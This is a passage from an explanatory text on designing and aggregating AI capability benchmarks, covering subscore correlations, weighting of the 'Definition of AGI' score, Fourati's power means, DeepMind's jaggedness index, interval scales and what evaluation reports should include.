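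**Specific failures** are useful evidence of separate abilities when they occur in both directions. If one system searches well but fills in forms badly, the forms may be harder, but difficulty can't also explain why another system does the opposite. Changing one feature of a task can also isolate a failure. Haznitrama and colleagues had models search for tokens hidden in boxes, which requires remembering which boxes have been opened. On the harder version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only images and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. It could keep track of the boxes, but not reliably from images, a weakness that a high general score would hide.

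A low correlation from a few models is much weaker evidence. The same researchers found a correlation of only 0.09 between scores on a visual pattern test and average benchmark performance. But they tested only ten models, so the 95% interval is about −0.57 to 0.68.

**Predicting new results** tests whether distinguishing between abilities is useful. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either one general factor or three factors. Three factors predicted the four professional-work benchmarks better, reducing squared error by 0.037 on scores with a variance of 1, and also predicted the other eight better. This happened even though parallel analysis had kept only one factor and the four professional-work benchmarks did not form a group of their own.

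The gain was small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The other 11 benchmarks included the remaining professional-work ones, so Zhu did not test whether academic benchmarks alone could predict professional work. Still, the result shows that a second dimension can improve predictions even when it is too weak for parallel analysis to keep, so a designer should run both tests.

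### When subscores correlate at 0.9

Suppose the searching and form-filling scores correlate at 0.9 across systems. The designer first needs to know how reliable they are, because noise lowers correlations. With equally reliable scores, the estimated true correlation is the observed one divided by their reliability. If the two scores vary equally and their errors are independent, the reliability of the gap between them is

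(reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation).

| Reliability of each score | Estimated true correlation | Reliability of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

In the top row, a system that seems better at searching than at forms has probably been lucky, so the designer should publish one score. In the bottom row, most of the variation in the gap is real. If each score has a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and about one system in 20 will have a gap at least 13 points above or below the average, which a buyer would want to know.

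Correlation is also unaffected by differences in average score. If every system scored exactly 40 points lower on forms than on searching, the correlation would be 1, but the combined score would not show that forms were the obstacle. So even with a correlation of 0.9, the designer should keep both scores if they are reliable and either the gap between them varies across systems or its average size affects a decision. Otherwise, a combined score is more useful because its margin of error is smaller. The designer should also recalculate the correlation within one generation of models, since a wide range of release dates can produce a correlation of 0.9 between skills that have little in common.

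### Counting one ability twice

Several subscores for the same ability give that ability extra influence on the total. For example, if algebra, geometry and word problems all measure mathematical ability and the benchmark has one score for writing, the total counts mathematical ability three times and writing once.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Word problems | Writing | Average of all four | Average with mathematics counted once |
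|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 67.5 | 75 |

System A wins if the designer averages the four scores, but System B wins if mathematics counts as a single score. Averaging gives mathematics three times the weight of writing only because the designer split it into more scores, as happened with the payment checkpoint. A designer may have good reasons to give mathematics more weight, but should say so.

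A fitted index can have the same problem. Epoch's formula treats a model's scores on different benchmarks as independent once its general capability is fixed. Ten similar mathematics benchmarks would therefore pull the estimate towards mathematical ability and make its margin of error too small.

Subscores can also correlate because they share items. If "planning" and "reasoning" each average ten items and have five in common, they will correlate at 0.5 even if all 15 items are unrelated. A system that fails a shared item also loses credit twice in the total. The designer should leave out the shared items when calculating the correlation, and count each item only once in the total.

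## Combining results into a score, a level or a profile

After removing duplicate subscores, a designer still has several numbers per system, but many readers want only one. When a system's results are out of order, the rule for combining them can determine which of two systems looks better. Suppose a benchmark has five levels, and a system passes a level by getting at least 80% of its items right.

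| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 70 |
| System B | 95 | 90 | 85 | 40 | 20 |

System B follows the designer's order exactly, while System A fails the lowest level and passes the next three.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level passed | 4 | 3 |
| Highest level passed with all lower ones passed | 0 | 3 |
| Number of levels passed | 3 | 3 |
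| Mean | 80 | 66 |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the scores' product) | 79 | 57 |
| Minimum | 60 | 20 |

### Which decision each rule suits

The highest level passed is the most useful result for warning of danger. If level 4 tests breaking into computer networks, system A is dangerous even if it fails level 1, yet the rule that requires all lower levels puts it at 0. But each extra level gives a system another chance to pass by luck. With 20 items per level, a system with a true success rate of 70% at every level would pass at least one of levels 4 and 5 about 42% of the time, so testers should retest any surprising pass with new items.

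For deployment, a buyer should require the levels that the job needs. B suits a job that needs levels 1 to 3, and A suits one that needs levels 2 to 4. Requiring *all* lower levels makes sense only if they are prerequisites or users will assume the system has them. Under that rule, bad luck on one level can also sharply lower the result. With 20 items per level, a system with a true success rate of 85% on every level has a 17% chance of failing level 1 and being rated 0. Using the minimum score suits jobs that need every ability, but the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low.

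The mean works well for tracking progress because an improvement at any level raises it and it does not jump when a result crosses the pass mark. However, a gain in a trivial ability can hide a loss in a vital one.

The geometric mean suits a job that uses all five abilities in turn. If errors are independent, A would complete such a job 31% of the time and B 6%. The geometric mean for each is the constant success rate per step that would give that completion rate.

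The number of levels passed is useful mainly when the levels are interchangeable. It doesn't show which levels are missing, just as the OECD's rule of awarding a level when most of its aspects are met doesn't show which aspects are missing. All three rules based on passing also depend on the pass mark. Lowering it to 60% would raise A from 0 to 5 under the strictest rule and leave B at 3.

A full profile lets readers apply whichever rule fits their decision. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of creativity, leading commercial models had the best overall scores, but no model was best in every domain. Someone choosing a model for one kind of creative work would therefore need the domain scores.

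### The "Definition of AGI" score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines a profile of ten cognitive domains into one percentage. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive abilities. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to a century of human test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI.

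| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The domains have smaller parts with their own weights. Retrieval, for example, gives 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently and 4 for not making up facts. Both models got 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding made-up facts.

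The definition specifies tasks, with examples, instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so two careful graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish an ability from a workaround for lacking it. A model that rereads a long record of earlier conversations has not stored them in long-term memory, and one that looks up facts on the web has not retrieved them from its own memory. This distinction is reasonable for diagnosing a model, but a buyer may care only whether the finished product can recall the information.

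Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories. They therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

### Objections to equal weights

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weights are a strong claim in themselves. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Reynolds would give each domain the weight

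w = λg + (1 − λ)s,

where g is the domain's share of the loadings on the general factor in people, s is a judgment of how much other abilities depend on it, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. The example weights run from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

Applying those weights to the published domain scores raises GPT-5 from 57% to 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to 30%. Reynolds objected that a system without long-term storage gets too much credit, but the example weights reduce storage's weight from 10% to 7%, so GPT-5 loses less for lacking it. Reynolds's advice to publish both totals, and the range of results as λ varies, is more useful than these example weights.

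The way a theory divides abilities also affects the total. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has published a list of human abilities that treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability (reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would give GPT-5 61%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total to sensorimotor skills, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues, such choices need to be disclosed even when the underlying theory is well established.

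Evidence that the theory holds for people does not show that the score is valid for AI systems. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes four roles that a taxonomy of human abilities can play in an evaluation, including summarising correlations, measuring a capability and predicting something outside the test. Each role needs its own evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score does not directly predict automation.

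### Averages that penalise weak spots

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself, because strength in one domain can make up for a complete lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that its weakest parts hold back, which fits badly with a plain average. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

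Mₚ is the ordinary mean when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1 and approaches the minimum as p falls further. Fourati's overall score is the average of Mₚ over p from −1 to 1.

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's overall score | 7 | 24 |

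(The 58 comes from an earlier version of GPT-5's scores.) The choice of average clearly matters far more here than the choice of weights.

However, GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because it scored 0 on storage. The reported figure is 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. With the final domain scores, a constant of one millionth (on a scale from 0 to 1) gives 15%, and a constant of one hundredth gives 39%, though a memory test could hardly distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of one hundredth. The overall score also depends on the constant.

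Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% is to the model's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, since there is no reason to expect percentages on two different tests to match. Plotting the average against p is more informative than giving only the final number, because a steep drop shows that a profile is uneven.

None of these totals covers the models of 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the proposed dimensions. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, another of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a public model would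 score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. According to a later note on the article, newer models had made Khoja more confident in this forecast, but the note gives no scores for them.

### DeepMind's measures of jaggedness

Researchers at Google DeepMind want to report how uneven a system is as well as how good it is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model *jagged* if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. The tasks can represent cognitive abilities (as in DeepMind's ten faculties), practical skills or the uses people make of AI. For each task *i*, the *jaggedness profile* gives the model's distance from the human average:

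zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ, limited to the range from −C to C,

where x is the model's score, μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation, and C is a limit such as 3. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these values,

J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N),

where z̄ is their mean and N the number of tasks. The change from one model generation to the next is ΔJ = Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁.

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. Humans averaged 6.24 points (standard deviation 3.5) on AIME 2025 and 64.2% (standard deviation 22.8) on ARC-AGI-1.

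| | AIME score | z | ARC score | z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

J fell by about 0.6 because the newer model improved more on the puzzles, its weaker task. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between them.

The example compares the models with expert humans in mathematics but not on the puzzles. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their J values would be about 2.0 and 1.3. The limit hides further gains in a very strong skill, such as hacking, so safety testers need the unlimited values. Reports also need to give the mean alongside J, because a model that is equally bad at everything has a J of 0. Noise in the task scores tends to raise J, so a model tested on few items can look more jagged than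 it is.

A high J is neither good nor bad in itself. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with one extreme skill and little common sense could cause accidents, but its weaknesses could stop it from carrying out a complex plan alone. They recommend tracking spikes in ability and the general floor, since a higher floor may make dangerous spikes more likely. They leave the link between these measures and real risks for future research.

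### Whether capability has a meaningful scale

Averages and jaggedness indices treat scores as if they were on an *interval scale*, where equal differences represent equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Critics object that no measure of general AI capability has this property. Nobody knows whether going from 20% to 40% on a benchmark is as big an improvement as going from 60% to 80%.

The problem affects claims about the speed of progress. Here are three successive models on one benchmark, with the same results on three scales.

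| Scale | First | Second | Third | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items passed | 50% | 80% | 95% | slows down |
| Log-odds of a pass | 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 | roughly steady |
| Chance of ten passes in a row | 0.1% | 11% | 60% | speeds up |

Averaging log-odds instead of percentages can also reverse a ranking. A system that scores 70% on each of two tests has a higher mean percentage than one that scores 40% and 98% (70% against 69%), but lower mean log-odds (0.85 against 1.74).

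Item response theory solves only part of this problem. In the Rasch model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing any item by about 2.7. Epoch's index gives each benchmark its own slope, so the same gain in capability changes the odds more on some benchmarks than on others. The distances between scores also depend on the assumed S-shaped curve, and another curve might fit nearly as well. Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure the odds of passing test items, which need not rise in proportion to broader mathematical ability.

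Measuring tasks in hours doesn't avoid the problem. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Its estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to those minutes, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress in AI before it. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is a little over one doubling.

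The objection holds for claims such as "halfway to AGI", which imply that every point toward 100 is an equal step. Khoja and Hiscott themselves expect that ordinary engineering is enough to gain most of the points GPT-5 is missing, but they think long-term memory needs a breakthrough.

Some comparisons don't require an interval scale. If one system does at least as well as another on every ability and better on at least one, it is ahead on any scale that keeps scores in order. A does not beat B in this way, because B is better at level 1. Percentages also have a plain meaning when the items are a fair sample of a real job. An assistant that completes 80% of bookings completes twice as many as one that completes 40%, though it may not be twice as capable.

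### What a report should contain

1. **The profile.** Give the score and number of items for every level or ability, with results for a named human group if there are any. "Level 4" alone would hide A's 60% at level 1.

2. **The uncertainty.** With 100 items per level, A's 85% at level 4 has a 95% interval of about 77% to 91%, so even the pass is uncertain. Test the differences between systems as well. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% (interval 48.9% to 58.4%), GPT-6 Sol 51.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 47.6%. Astra was significantly ahead of DeepSeek, but Sol did not differ significantly from either. A list that simply ranked them first, second and third would hide this.

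3. **The aggregation rule and the reason for it.** State the weights, the pass mark and the decision that the total is meant to support. Add the result under at least one other defensible rule. A reader who sees that A is at level 4 under one rule and 0 under another will know to look at the profile.

4. **The order reversals.** List which systems passed a higher level and failed a lower one, how often this happened on repeated attempts, and which checks the result survived. Include any items the designer removed, with the fault found in each.

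5. **The item-level data.** Publish the result of every attempt at every item, with the model version, date, tools and test setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, as AGI Society reports. If the questions must stay secret, the designer can replace them with numbers and skill labels, so that other researchers can still count reversals and try different rules.
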